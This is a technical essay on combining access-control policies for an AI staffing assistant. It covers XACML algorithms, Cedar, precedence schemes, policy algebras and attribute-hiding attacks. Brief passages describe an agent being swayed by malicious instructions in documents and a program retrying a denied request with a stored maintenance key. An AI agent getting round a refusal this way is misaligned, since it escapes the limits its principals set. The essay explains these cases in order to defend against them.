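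The choice of algorithm can also affect obligations. Under permit-overrides, the software may stop at the first policy that permits, and the standard lets it evaluate the policies in any order. If the director's grant permits a message unconditionally and a second policy permits it but requires a log entry, the gateway might log the message on one occasion and not on another. XACML has ordered versions of both overrides that avoid this by fixing the sequence. Under deny-overrides, the problem doesn't arise for permits, because the software must check every policy for a denial before it can permit anything.

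### The fixed rule in AWS and Cedar

AWS IAM and Cedar don't offer a choice of combining algorithm. Both deny a request if any policy denies it or if no policy permits it, which amounts to deny-overrides followed by a default of deny.

The two kinds of refusal in AWS have different effects when policies combine. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* covers requests where one policy belongs to the user and another to the resource. If one policy allows the request and the other doesn't mention it, AWS allows it. A policy that doesn't mention the request therefore works like "not applicable", and only a written denial works like "deny". However, according to AWS, the policies that control who may take on a role or use an encryption key must themselves allow the request.

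A fixed rule that bans override permissions makes policies easier to read. An administrator who bans external mail doesn't have to check what other teams have written or will write later, because no permission can cancel the ban. Adding a ban can never grant access. The company can therefore combine two sets of policies by putting all of them into a single set.

Cedar differs from XACML in how it handles errors. If a policy fails during evaluation, Cedar ignores it and decides from the rest. This is harmless if the policy could only grant access, but if it is a ban, Cedar no longer enforces it. For the 5 p.m. message, XACML's deny-overrides gives "indeterminate", and a deny-biased gateway refuses. Cedar would allow the message if the security office's rule caused an error. A company that relies on Cedar for its bans should write them so that a missing fact can't cause an error, or have the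 gateway refuse any request whose evaluation reports an error.

### When someone needs an exception

Letting any ban override every permission also blocks legitimate exceptions. A hospital example from Ramli and colleagues illustrates the problem, although they use it only to show how the algorithms work. Doctors may read any patient's medical record but may write records only for their own patients. In an emergency, a doctor reads the record of another doctor's patient and treats the patient, but the system then blocks the doctor from recording what happened.

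The hospital could fix this by adding a rule to its patient record policy that permits emergency entries, because permit-overrides combines that policy with the one containing the ban. But anyone who can edit the patient record policy could then override every ban on writing medical records. The new rule wouldn't work in the policy containing the ban, because deny-overrides combines the rules there.

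AWS and Cedar have no outer level where a permit can override a ban, so somebody has to edit the ban. Suppose the director needs the staffing summary to go out at 8 p.m. because the board meets the next morning. In Cedar, the IT department could write its ban like this, assuming that the gateway supplies the hour and a record of any approval:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"sendMail",
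  resource
)
when { context.hour >= 18 }
unless { context has lateApproval && context.lateApproval };
```

Without the `has` test, an evening request with no `lateApproval` value would cause an error, Cedar would skip the ban, and the assistant could send mail all night. Even when written correctly, the exception works only because the IT department foresaw the need for it.

An agent that is denied an action at 8 p.m. may have nobody to ask for approval. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to the Authorization API, proposes a procedure for this. The policy service returns false but indicates that the gateway can request approval. The gateway submits the request and receives a handle, which it can use to check progress hours or days later, even after a restart. Once somebody approves, the gateway asks the policy service for a new decision, and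 only that decision can allow the action.

McGuinness distinguishes a request that needs approval from one that lacks information. If the gateway could satisfy the policy by supplying the recipient's department, it should do so. Approval is for cases where the necessary authority doesn't exist yet and somebody has to create it.

Even with this procedure, the policy must include exceptions. If the IT department's ban has no exception for approved requests, the new decision will be another denial. An approval applies to a particular subject, action and resource, plus any facts in the request's context that the policy service lists as relevant. If the recipient's address is in the context but the service doesn't list it, an approval to email Lena Ortiz would also cover a message to somebody else.

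### Which rule should prevail

The two override algorithms use only the decisions that the rules return. A company can also use who wrote each rule, when it was written, and how narrow it is to decide which of two conflicting rules should apply. There are four common ways to do this.

Precedence by specificity applies the narrower rule when two rules conflict. One rule is more specific than another if it covers only some of the requests that the other covers, and no others. The argument for this method is that whoever wrote the narrower rule probably had the case in mind. It also lets people add exceptions to a ban without editing it. But often neither rule is more specific. The director's grant covers mail to one person at any hour, and the IT department's ban covers automated mail to anybody after 6 p.m. Each covers requests that the other doesn't, so specificity can't settle the conflict.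 The method also gives a lot of power to anyone who can write narrow rules, since a permission for one external address would override a ban on all external mail.

Under precedence by authority, the rule from the higher-ranking author applies. This matches how companies already settle disputes, and a subordinate can't evade a ban by wording a permission cleverly. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service built on Cedar that uses configured priorities in a similar way. A permit takes effect unless a higher-priority denial overrides it. However, somebody has to assign the ranks, and departments such as human resources and security may not outrank each other. A broad permission from a senior author can also cancel a careful restriction by the team that knows the data.

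First-applicable sets precedence by order. Its advantage is that anyone can find the rule that applies by reading down a single list. An exception goes above the general rule. This works well when one team maintains the list. When two companies merge their lists, nothing determines which rules go on top, so whoever arranges the new list settles every conflict in it, perhaps without noticing.

When rules conflict, precedence by recency applies the newest one, on the grounds that it reflects what people want now. This suits a user who changes instructions halfway through a task. It works badly when a user's rules conflict with an employer's, because a grant made for today's task is nearly always newer than the company's standing bans and so would override them.

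The four can disagree about a single request. Suppose the assistant tries to email Lena Ortiz at 8 p.m. in July, and the company's list contains these rules, all of which apply:

| Position | Author | Written | Rule | Prevails by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IT department | March | Permit agents to email company addresses | Order |
| 2 | Security office, the highest authority | January | Deny mail from agents after 6 p.m. | Authority |
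| 3 | Operations director | May | Permit the staffing assistant to email Lena Ortiz after 6 p.m. | Specificity |
| 4 | Human resources | June | Deny all mail from the staffing assistant | Recency |

Deciding by order or specificity allows the message, while deciding by authority or recency blocks it. It isn't obvious which result the company would want, because the rules don't show whether human resources knew about the director's exception and meant to end it, or didn't know about it and would have made room for it.

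Companies can sensibly combine these principles by using authority to settle conflicts between departments and specificity to settle conflicts within a single department, where a narrow rule is most likely to be a deliberate exception to a broad one. If a conflict remains, the gateway can refuse the request and report the conflict. The policy language that Margheri and colleagues use has two "consensus" algorithms for similar situations, which don't choose a winner when policies disagree.

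### A user's grant against an organisation's ban

Legg and Dangerville give an example in which two parties set policy for the same data. The person whose information it is decides some aspects of its disclosure, and the enterprise that holds it decides others. In XACML, an enclosing policy specifies the combining algorithm for both policies, so whoever writes it decides in advance how all conflicts are resolved.

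For company resources, the user shouldn't be the one to make exceptions, since the director can't approve access that the company has withheld. The case is less clear when a ban applies only to agents. The director may be free to send the summary by hand at 8 p.m., in which case the grant doesn't exceed their own authority. But the IT department is responsible for what programs do on the mail system, so its ban should hold until the department, or someone it has chosen, makes an exception.

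Conversely, suppose the company lets agents read every shared folder, but the director approves access to only one spreadsheet. The company's permission shouldn't give the assistant access to the other files, because the assistant is working under the director's grant.

Deny-overrides doesn't guarantee this. The director's grant has no rule about the other files, so it evaluates to "not applicable", and the company's permission alone decides the outcome. A department with no rule about a request has no view on it, but a grant is meant to be a complete list of what the agent may do, so the gateway should treat anything missing from it as a denial. In XACML, an administrator can apply deny-unless-permit to the grant by itself, then combine the result with the departments' policies under deny-overrides. The assistant can then act only if the director has approved the action and no department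 bans it.

An individual's decision can sometimes override an organisation's. Margheri and colleagues model a European service that lets a pharmacist in one country retrieve a foreign patient's prescriptions. The patient's home country checks each request against policies that express the patient's consent. The pharmacy can't supply that consent on the patient's behalf, however senior the pharmacist is. Authority to settle conflicts therefore has to be assigned separately for each resource, because no single ranking of people covers everything an agent can reach.

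The agent shouldn't settle conflicts itself, because a malicious instruction in a document it reads could influence its choice. It can still ask for an exception, but McGuinness's draft lets each organisation decide who may approve one. The draft forbids an automated requester from making up information that the approval form requires. If the form requires a business reason and the agent doesn't have one, the request has to go to somebody who does.

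## Algebras for composing access policies

A company can use only the combining algorithms that its policy language offers. In *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control*, Bruns, Dantas and Huth (2007) object that these sets of algorithms tend to be ad hoc, and that their designers don't explain whether a set includes too many ways of combining policies or too few.

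An algebra replaces the list with a few operators and the laws they obey. In arithmetic, for example, *a* × (*b* + *c*) equals *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* for any numbers. Similar laws for policies let an administrator simplify a long combination, check that two combinations always give the same decisions, or prove that a combination never allows certain requests. Some of these proofs hold for any component policies, so they remain valid when another team edits its policy.

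### Policies as sets of triples

*An algebra for composing access control policies* (Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, 2002) develops an algebra that the three researchers first published in 2000. In this algebra, a policy is a set of (subject, object, action) triples. For example, the triple (assistant, plan, read) lets the assistant read the staffing plan. The policy denies any access whose triple isn't in the set.

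The algebra works on these sets, regardless of how each team wrote its rules, because merging the rules themselves can grant unintended access. Suppose one system allows only listed accesses and another allows everything except listed accesses. If someone pastes both rules into one file, the second rule allows everything it doesn't list, including accesses the first system would deny. With sets, the administrator chooses an operator to specify how the two combine.

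There are seven operators, and the examples in the table come from Bonatti and colleagues:

| Operator | Notation | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | *P* + *Q* | Triples in either policy | Any division's administrator can let someone through the main gate |
| Conjunction | *P* & *Q* | Triples in both policies | Every authority with a say over a patient's folder must agree |
| Subtraction | *P* − *Q* | Triples in *P* but not in *Q* | A hospital division revokes access to its trial data |
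| Closure | *P* \* *R* | *P*, plus everything the rules *R* derive from it | A permission for a group extends to its members |
| Scoping restriction | *P*^*c* | Triples in *P* that meet condition *c* | A librarian's policy counts only for reading |
| Overriding | o(*P*, *Q*, *R*) | (*P* − *R*) + (*Q* & *R*) | A borrower with an overdue book needs a librarian to vouch for the loan |
| Template | τ*X*.*P* | A policy with a blank, *X*, to fill in later | Another authority has yet to write its part |

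Subtraction acts as a deny rule, and its position in the formula determines how strong the denial is. Let *N* contain the accesses to forbid. In (*P* − *N*) + *Q*, the denial is only an exception to *P*, and *Q* can restore the access. In (*P* + *Q*) − *N*, neither *P* nor *Q* can restore it. Bonatti and colleagues note that other languages often confuse these two uses of a denial.

Overriding replaces part of one policy with part of another. In the library example, *P* is the ordinary lending policy, *R* is a list of blocked loans, and *Q* contains the loans that a librarian has vouched for. Overriding removes the blocked loans from *P* and puts back the ones that a librarian has vouched for (*Q* & *R*). However, *Q* & *R* doesn't depend on *P*, so it can include loans that the ordinary policy never allowed. An administrator can prevent this by limiting *R* to loans that *P* already allows,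 for example with a scoping restriction.

### Two teams and a grant

Suppose the document team and the database team each have a policy for the staffing assistant. The document team's policy, *D*, has an entry for exporting the staff table, so that spreadsheets can import its figures. The database team's policy, *B*, has an entry for editing the staffing plan, so that query results can go straight into it. *G* is the director's grant. The assistant is the subject of every triple, so the table shows only the object and the action:

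| Access | *D* | *B* | *G* | *D* & *B* | *D* + *B* | *D*^documents + *B*^tables | The previous column & *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, read | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan, edit | | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| Rota, read | Yes | | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Staff table, query | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff table, export | Yes | | | | Yes | | |
| Offices table, query | | Yes | | | Yes | Yes | |
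| Lena Ortiz, send | | | Yes | | | | |

Restricting each policy to its own team's resources before adding them leaves the assistant with four accesses. Plain addition would also let it edit the plan, which the document team never allowed, and export the staff table, which the database team never allowed. Conjunction doesn't work for these two services because no triple appears in both *D* and *B*, so *D* & *B* is empty and the assistant can't do anything.

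The grant has to be joined by conjunction, because the director and the service must both allow each access. Adding it instead would let the assistant read the rota without the director's approval.

The last column doesn't include sending mail, because no policy in the sum covers the mail service. Suppose the mail team's policy, *M*, lets the assistant write to Lena Ortiz and to a list of all staff. The full formula is then:

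```
(D^documents + B^tables + M^addresses) & G
```

It allows exactly the three accesses in the grant.

Several authorities should combine their policies by conjunction only if each of them has a veto. Addition is correct at the main gate, where several administrators rule on the same request but one approval is enough because each knows who needs to reach their own division.

A hospital policy in Bonatti and colleagues uses both kinds of combination. Radiology, surgery and medicine each write a policy restricted to their own data, and the hospital adds the three together. Laboratory tests also need the patient's consent, so the hospital overrides that part of the sum:

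```
o(Prad^radiology + Psurg^surgery + Pmed^medicine, Pconsents, ^lab-tests)
```

The last argument is shorthand for the part of the sum that concerns laboratory tests. For those tests, the formula allows an access only if both the hospital and the patient allow it.

### What the operators make provable

The staffing formula can serve as a template, with *D*, *B*, *M* and *G* as blanks. Whatever the teams write, the result can't contain a triple that *G* lacks, because a conjunction contains only triples that are in both parts. Containment therefore holds, at least as far as triples can describe what the assistant does. Definiteness also holds, since a triple is either in the set or not. The formula doesn't guarantee sufficiency, because the database team could withdraw access to the staff table.

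Conjunction also distributes over addition, as multiplication does in arithmetic:

```
(D^documents + B^tables) & G  =  (D^documents & G) + (B^tables & G)
```

A company can therefore check the grant once at a gateway or separately at each service, and the decisions will be the same.

Proofs can also show which parts of a formula are essential. In the hospital's oncology division, one policy controls the cancer register and another controls experimental treatments. Treatments also need approval from the clinical trials office:

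```
Pregister^register + (Ptrials^treatments & Papproval)
```

If nothing is both a register entry and a treatment, nobody can access a treatment without approval. Bonatti and colleagues then remove the restriction on the first policy and show that this guarantee fails. Suppose the register policy contains one triple about a treatment and the other two policies are empty. The sum includes that triple, although the trials office approved nothing.

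The same method can find a formula that permits no requests, whichever policies it combines. In o(*X* & *Y*, *X* − *Y*, *Y*), the first step takes what *X* and *Y* share and removes everything in *Y*, which leaves nothing. The second step keeps only the part of *X* − *Y* that is in *Y*, which also leaves nothing.

A component can be a system that only answers yes or no to each request, such as an office that approves accesses one at a time. Bonatti and colleagues translate their formulas into logic programs, which a computer can partly evaluate in advance. This turns the known policies into a list of possible accesses, and the program queries the office only when a request depends on its answer.

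### Policies that offer a choice

Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for a report, one local and one using a hosted service. A company might accept either plan but not want an agent to hold the permissions for both. A single set of triples can't express this, because if it contains both groups of permissions, the agent has them all.

In Wijesekera and Jajodia's *A propositional policy algebra for access control* (2003), a policy takes an assignment of permissions to subjects and produces one or more new assignments, any of which is acceptable. The algebra's operators can combine the outcomes of two policies or apply one policy to the results of another. The algebra is called propositional because it treats each policy as a unit and ignores how it was specified. Its laws help determine whether a combined policy is consistent, complete and deterministic, based on whether its parts are.

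### PBel: conflict as an answer

A set of triples, like a yes-or-no answer, doesn't distinguish a forbidden request from one that no rule covers. In *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, Bruns and Huth (2011) address this with the policy language PBel. A PBel policy returns grant, deny, conflict or gap, where a gap means that no rule applies. The four values come from a logic that Nuel Belnap published in 1977 for reasoning with incomplete and contradictory information.

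PBel ranks the values in two ways. By permissiveness, deny is lowest and grant is highest, with conflict and gap in between. By information, gap is lowest and conflict is highest, because a conflict contains both a reason to grant and a reason to deny. The operator ⊕ pools the information from two policies:

| ⊕ | Gap | Grant | Deny | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Grant | Deny | Conflict |
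| Grant | Grant | Grant | Conflict | Conflict |
| Deny | Deny | Conflict | Deny | Conflict |
| Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

At 5 p.m., the director's grant permits mail to Lena Ortiz and the IT department's evening ban doesn't apply, so ⊕ gives "grant". At 8 p.m., both apply, so it gives "conflict". A second operator can replace that answer, as in (*grant* ⊕ *ban*)[conflict ↦ *security*], which uses the security office's policy for disputed requests and leaves all other answers unchanged. XACML's deny-overrides would return "deny" at 8 p.m., so policies at the next level up would have no information about whether there had been a conflict.

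Bruns and Huth show why defaults should come last with the example of a city that merges the policies of two libraries. One library lets the public use its coatroom. The other has no coatroom and no rule about one. If the city merges the policies first and then turns any remaining gaps and conflicts into denials, the result is a grant. If each library turns its own gaps into denials before the merger, the city gets a conflict between one grant and one denial, which the final step turns into a denial.

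PBel can also reveal problems that a priority order hides. Bruns and Huth translate a university computing department's six firewall rules, where the first rule that applies decides. The fifth accepts all incoming traffic from trusted machines, and the sixth blocks incoming traffic. When the two rules are combined with ⊕, they conflict, so an administrator can check whether the fifth is a deliberate exception. The rules also have a gap, because none covers invalid outgoing traffic.

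The algebra can express these properties as comparisons between policies. A policy has no gaps if turning its gaps into denials never makes it less permissive. It has no conflicts if turning its conflicts into denials never removes information. Administrators who want a definite answer from the start can use a restricted version of PBel whose operators produce only "grant" and "deny".

PBel also addresses the complaint about having too many or too few ways of combining policies, because its operators are functionally complete. Any table that assigns one of the four answers to each combination of component answers can be written as a PBel formula. Extra operators may be convenient, but they would not increase what PBel can express.

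### D-algebra: sets of possible decisions

PBel has no separate value for a policy that failed to evaluate. Ni, Bertino and Lobo (2009), in *D-Algebra for Composing Access Control Policy Decisions*, propose a more general structure in which the designer chooses the set of decisions. To model XACML, they represent each answer as the set of decisions that might be correct:

| Set | Meaning |
|---|---|
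| {permit}, {deny} or {not applicable} | The policy returned that answer |
| {permit, not applicable} | Indeterminate{P} |
| {deny, not applicable} | Indeterminate{D} |
| {permit, deny, not applicable} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| {permit, deny} | A conflict |
| The empty set | There is no policy |

A conflict and a failure now have different values, and the value for a failure shows what the policy might have decided.

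D-algebra has three basic operations: ⊕, ¬ and ⊗. For XACML, ⊕ is the union of two sets, and ¬ gives everything outside a set. ⊗ returns the full set if two sets are equal and the empty set if they differ.

The equality test lets a policy writer turn any decision table into a formula, one row at a time. Suppose a row maps answers *a* and *b* to *c*. The formula for that row is the intersection of *x* ⊗ *a*, *y* ⊗ *b* and *c*. If *x* is *a* and *y* is *b*, the result is *c*, and otherwise it is empty. The union of the row formulas reproduces the table. D-algebra is therefore functionally complete, and finding a formula is quick. Ni and colleagues write that no other algebra for composing policies had both properties.

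Bruns and Huth object that D-algebra gives the set of decisions little structure and no account of where it should come from. PBel's two orderings are directly meaningful to administrators, who may want to know whether a revised policy is more permissive than the old one. D-algebra's axioms don't include such a comparison, so the designer has to add one.

### PTaCL: which requests a policy covers

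D-algebra combines policies' decisions but has no notation for the requests that each policy covers. PTaCL (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) has one language for describing those requests and another for combining the decisions. A PTaCL request is a set of named attributes, such as a role, a file and an action, so it can also include details that don't fit in a triple, such as a recipient or a time of day. If a request is missing attributes, PTaCL returns every decision that the missing information leaves possible.

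PTaCL builds policies from the constants "allow" and "deny" with four constructions. The first limits a policy to requests that match a description. "And" joins two policies, "not" swaps "allow" and "deny", and "deny by default" turns "not applicable" into "deny". The last three are functionally complete for the answers "allow", "deny" and "not applicable".

Crampton and Morisset use them to define other operators, including two more versions of "and". The three versions differ only in how they treat a policy that doesn't apply:

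| The two answers | and | and∪ | and∩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Allow, not applicable | Not applicable | Allow | Not applicable |
| Deny, not applicable | Deny | Deny | Not applicable |

For the staffing assistant, and∪ is right for combining departments' bans, because a department with no rule about an access shouldn't block it. Plain "and" is right for combining a service's policy with the director's grant, because it gives "allow" only when both have a rule that allows the access. Deny by default refuses any other access.

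Crampton and Morisset also help explain why the same few algorithms appear in so many policy languages. Suppose an operator must meet these conditions:

- Two identical answers give that same answer.
- A policy that doesn't apply has no effect.
- A permit and a denial always produce one or the other.

Only deny-overrides and permit-overrides qualify if the order of the policies must not affect the result. If order may matter, first-applicable and last-applicable also qualify, though hardly any system uses last-applicable. XACML's other three algorithms break the first condition. Deny-unless-permit, for example, turns two "not applicable" results into a denial.

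### Where PBel and D-algebra disagree with XACML

The differences from XACML that Ramli and colleagues report arise when policies fail to evaluate. Their example for PBel treats "indeterminate" as a conflict and uses permit-overrides, which Bruns and Huth write as (*p* ⊕ *q*)[conflict ↦ deny]. If *p* permits and *q* fails, ⊕ gives a conflict, which the formula turns into a denial, whereas XACML returns a permit.

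The formula looks like a misprint. It also returns a denial when one policy permits and the other denies, though permit-overrides should permit. Replacing conflicts with grants corrects both cases but creates a more dangerous error. Suppose one policy denies a message, and the other contains only a ban that can't be evaluated because the staff directory is down. XACML returns "deny", since neither policy could have permitted the message. The corrected formula treats the failed ban as a conflict, combines it with the denial to give another conflict, and turns that into a grant.

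The underlying problem is that XACML has six possible answers, counting the three kinds of indeterminate, and PBel has four. Bruns and Huth write that "indeterminate" should probably count sometimes as a conflict and sometimes as a gap. Ramli and colleagues reply that Bruns and Huth don't explain when it should count as each.

D-algebra has enough values, but its published formula for permit-overrides also goes wrong. Suppose two departments each permit mail to employees, and the directory is down. Both policies return Indeterminate{P}, or {permit, not applicable}. The formula combines them like this:

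1. The union of the two sets is {permit, not applicable}.
2. If either answer were exactly {permit}, the formula would remove "deny" and "not applicable". Neither is, so nothing changes.
3. The formula removes "not applicable" unless that is the only element the two sets share, or one of the sets is empty. Here they also share "permit", so it removes "not applicable".
4. The result is {permit}.

XACML returns Indeterminate{P}, so a deny-biased gateway would refuse the message. The D-algebra formula permits it, although neither department could establish that the recipient was an employee.

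The formula is wrong, but D-algebra is functionally complete, so someone could write a correct formula from XACML's decision table. A proof about the faulty formula would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to a gateway that follows the standard. Anyone who uses an algebra to reason about a real product therefore has to check that the algebra's operators match the product's behaviour, including when evaluation fails.

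### The shared vocabulary

All these algebras assume that the policies they combine describe requests in the same terms. Bonatti and colleagues take the sets of subjects, objects and actions as given. PBel leaves the description of requests to whoever applies it. D-algebra starts from decisions other systems have already made about the same request, and PTaCL compares the names and values of attributes.

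Services often don't share these terms. If the document service calls an action "view" and the director's grant calls it "read", the conjunction of the two policies is empty, so the assistant can't open the plan even though everyone has agreed that it may. Somebody has to decide that the two words mean the same thing. PBel can then reduce the problem by rewriting a request before a policy evaluates it, so that a "read" request gets the answer the policy would give to "view".

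A mistake in that decision can also give the assistant too much access. Suppose both policies contain (assistant, plan, read), but in the document service "read" also covers the spreadsheet's earlier versions, which the director never meant to share. The triples match, and the proof that the combined policy stays within the grant is correct. The assistant can still open the earlier versions, because the proof only compares triples, and the service determines what access each triple gives.

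## How a combined policy can allow more than was approved

A combined policy can allow too much even if every component is correct and everyone uses the same terms. Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. Whoever joins two policies decides what happens at that boundary, often without realizing it.

### Widening within a single decision

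Some services treat an answer of "not applicable" as permission. The document team's policy contains only permissions, because the document service refuses everything else. Suppose the company copies that policy unchanged to a permit-biased gateway, which refuses a request only if the answer is "deny". The gateway will then allow everything the policy omits. For example, if the assistant asks to delete the staffing plan, the answer is "not applicable" because the policy has no rule about deletion, so the gateway allows the request.

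Reviewers can catch this more easily if the policy states its default. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway for agents that applies a default to any tool the policy omits. The shipped default is "deny", and changing it to "allow" would permit every omitted tool. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), each policy includes its own default, and the setting `ExplicitPermImplicitProh` denies anything the policy doesn't explicitly permit.

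Combining policies can also hide an error. Suppose the director's grant permits a message to a non-employee, but the security office's ban on such mail can't be evaluated because the staff directory is down. Permit-overrides still returns "permit", so the gateway gets no sign that a check failed. The error doesn't change the result here, because permit-overrides would have ignored a working ban too. It was the wrong algorithm for combining a ban. Under permit-unless-deny, and in Cedar, the error does widen access, because a working ban would have blocked the message.

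An empty list in a policy can mean "no limit". In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, an access rule can list the names of the resources it covers. According to the documentation for that field, "An empty set means that everything is allowed." Suppose the director's grant lets the assistant read one stored password, `staffing-db`, while the security office lets agents read only `mail-relay`. The two lists share no names, so their conjunction is empty and the assistant should get neither password. If a program writes that empty list into a Kubernetes rule for stored passwords, the rule lets the assistant read all of them.

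Scopes have a similar problem. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), a client requests every scope a server advertises if the server doesn't list the ones the client needs.

A ban can disappear when the receiving system cannot express it. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, RBAC permissions are "purely additive", with no deny rules. Suppose a company lets an agent read every configuration file in a project except `payroll-settings`. An administrator can copy the permission into Kubernetes but not the exception. Listing the other files by name would preserve the ban, but the agent could not read files added later.

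Checking the receiving system for conflicts won't reveal that a denial was lost. *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies* (Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, 2005) notes that role-based access control has no denials, so conflicts between permissions and denials can't occur in it.

The program around an agent may also hold a broader credential than the one a service has refused. Suppose the database denies the assistant's token access to the offices table, and the program retries with a maintenance key that its operator stored months ago. The database applies its rules correctly both times, but the assistant still gets data outside its grant.

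*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a broker that makes an agent's changes to cloud resources only when a certificate authorises them. An agent or its surrounding program could bypass this check if either held a standing cloud role with broad permissions. The design therefore requires "zero standing mutation credentials", meaning that neither may keep a credential that can change anything. The broker also blocks a request if it can't check whether the certificate has been revoked.

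### When a request leaves something out

Suppose a company lets everyone in the operations group query the staff table, but denies contractors. If a contractor in the group sends a request that gives their status as "contractor", the denial applies. If the request omits employment status, the denial doesn't match and only the permission applies, so the contractor can query the table even though nothing in the request is false.

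Tschantz and Krishnamurthi describe two ways to interpret a missing fact, using the example of a university rule that lets anyone who isn't a faculty member enrol in courses. Under the implicit interpretation, the system treats a person as non-faculty if the request doesn't describe them as faculty, so they can enrol because the system never checked. Under the explicit interpretation, the request must state that the person isn't faculty. This is safer, but requests may need to list many things that aren't true, unless the policy evaluator retrieves missing facts as it needs them.

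A user may be able to gain access by deliberately omitting information from a request. Crampton and Morisset, who believe they were the first to identify the problem, call this an attribute-hiding attack. In their example, company A lets its employees read confidential files unless they also work for its competitor, company B. Someone who works for both can read the files by leaving their job at B out of the request.

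Their language, PTaCL, has three possible results when it compares a request with the description of the requests a policy covers: a match, no match, or a missing attribute. If an attribute is missing, PTaCL works out what would happen if the policy applied and what would happen if it didn't, and keeps both answers. With deny-overrides, the contractor example works like this:

| Status in the request | Permission for operations | Ban on contractors | Possible results | Gateway's action |
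|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Allow | Not applicable | Allow | Allows |
| Contractor | Allow | Deny | Deny | Refuses |
| Missing | Allow | Not applicable or deny | Allow or deny | Refuses |

The gateway allows a request only if "allow" is the sole possible result. The aim is that leaving out information should never gain access. Crampton and Morisset prove a theorem that gives this guarantee under certain conditions. If *q*′ is the request *q* with some facts removed, and ⟦*p*⟧(*q*) is the set of possible results of policy *p*, then:

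```
⟦p⟧(q) ⊆ ⟦p⟧(q′)
```

Removing facts from a request can add possible results but can't eliminate any, so if the shorter request can only produce "allow", the full request can only produce "allow" too.

The theorem has two conditions. The policy must not mark any attribute as optional, because PTaCL treats a missing optional attribute as "no match". And whatever supplies the attributes must give either all the values of an attribute or none. Suppose the request for the employee of both companies lists A as an employer but leaves out B. The employer attribute isn't missing, so PTaCL compares A with B, finds no match, and doesn't apply the ban.

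If an attribute source might give only some of the values, Crampton and Morisset can still guarantee that no one gains anything by hiding facts, but only for policies built from a smaller set of operators. That set excludes standard deny-overrides. It includes their plain "and", which gives "not applicable" when one policy allows a request and the other doesn't apply, and the gateway then refuses the request.

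Bans are harder to write under plain "and". A ban on contractors, for example, would also block ordinary employees, because the ban doesn't apply to them. The company would have to replace it with a requirement that the request include the status "employee". Anyone recorded as both an employee and a contractor would pass, so the replacement works only if each person has a single status.

The source of the facts matters as much as the policy's logic. If the agent's own program supplies them, an attacker who controls that program can leave out whatever counts against the agent. A gateway that looks up employment status itself prevents this, although the directory may be incomplete. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for resources an agent obtains during its work, which quarantines them while establishing their actual state from authenticated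 information.

### Three properties of a policy language

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi define three properties that help people predict what a policy will do when a request or the policy itself changes:

- **Safety.** If one request contains all the facts in another and perhaps more, the fuller request never gets a refusal where the shorter one gets a grant.
- **Monotonicity.** Adding a component policy never turns a grant into a refusal.
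- **Independent composition.** The request and each component's decision on it are enough to determine the combined decision.

A policy language is safe if leaving information out of a request can never gain the requester access. If a language isn't safe, requests have to be complete, not just truthful.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi test a simplified version of XACML with a policy for a log. The first rule denies access to doctors, and the second permits everyone. The policy uses first-applicable, but deny-overrides gives the same results. A request that doesn't mention the user's role is permitted, while the same request with the role "doctor" is denied, so neither algorithm is safe for this policy. If the policy starts with only the second rule, a doctor can read the log. Adding the first rule above it removes that access, so neither algorithm is monotonic. Both have independent composition,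 since an administrator can evaluate each rule separately and then combine the answers.

Subtraction, from Bonatti and colleagues' algebra, gives different results. *P* − *N* has independent composition, because the result depends only on whether an access is in *P* and whether it is in *N*. It isn't monotonic, because adding an access to *N* can remove it from the result. It is safe in a limited sense, because every request is a triple that names a subject, an object and an action, with nothing left out. But if the company builds *N* from a list of contractors that omits one person, that person keeps access. A test of requests won't find the omission, because it is in the policy.

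| Question | Deny-overrides | First-applicable | Subtraction (*P* − *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | No | No | Yes, for requests that are complete triples |
| Is it monotonic? | No, a new ban can remove access | No, a new ban can remove access if it comes early enough | No, adding to *N* can remove access |
| Does it have independent composition? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a new component grant access? | Yes, if no other policy denies it | Yes, if no earlier policy decides | Only by adding to *P* |

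The last question isn't one of Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's properties, but it matters most for containment. Monotonicity guarantees only that new policies won't take access away. Permit-overrides is monotonic, and under it a single careless permission can cancel every ban. Least privilege requires the opposite guarantee, that new policies can't add access. Conjunction provides this, which is another reason to use it to join the director's grant to the services' policies.

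Tschantz and Krishnamurthi don't claim that every language should have all three properties. They suggest that a designer could make XACML safe by removing deny rules, but a company would then lose the bans it relies on. They also say that user studies would be needed to find out whether the properties make policies easier for people to understand.

Lithium, a policy language based on first-order logic, lacks independent composition because it draws conclusions from all its rules together. Suppose one rule lets students read a log, and another lets anyone who isn't a student read it. Bob requests access without stating whether he is a student. Neither rule alone is enough to establish that he may read the log, so each returns "not applicable". Together they permit it, because he either is a student or isn't.

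Now suppose both rules are about editing the log, while Bob still asks to read it. Each rule again returns "not applicable", but this time the combination does too. The same pair of answers produced two different results, so an administrator can't work out the combined decision from the separate ones. A more restricted language, L5, excludes rules that interact in this way. Both languages are safe, but L5 also has independent composition and can express fewer policies.

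These tests apply to a finished policy, but companies often extend their policies later. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) studies what a policy's structure guarantees no matter how people settle its pending decisions or extend it.

### Links between separately run systems

Independent composition applies to decisions about a single request. It doesn't help an administrator find access that passes through several systems, because no one system contains the whole chain.

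Gong and Qian model each system as a graph. Each node is an entity, made up of a user and that user's file, and an arrow from one entity to another means that the first can access the second. Access is transitive, so if Alice can access Bob and Bob can access Charles, Alice can access Charles. Administrators then add a set of links between systems, *F*, and may list forbidden links, *R*, which take priority over *F*.

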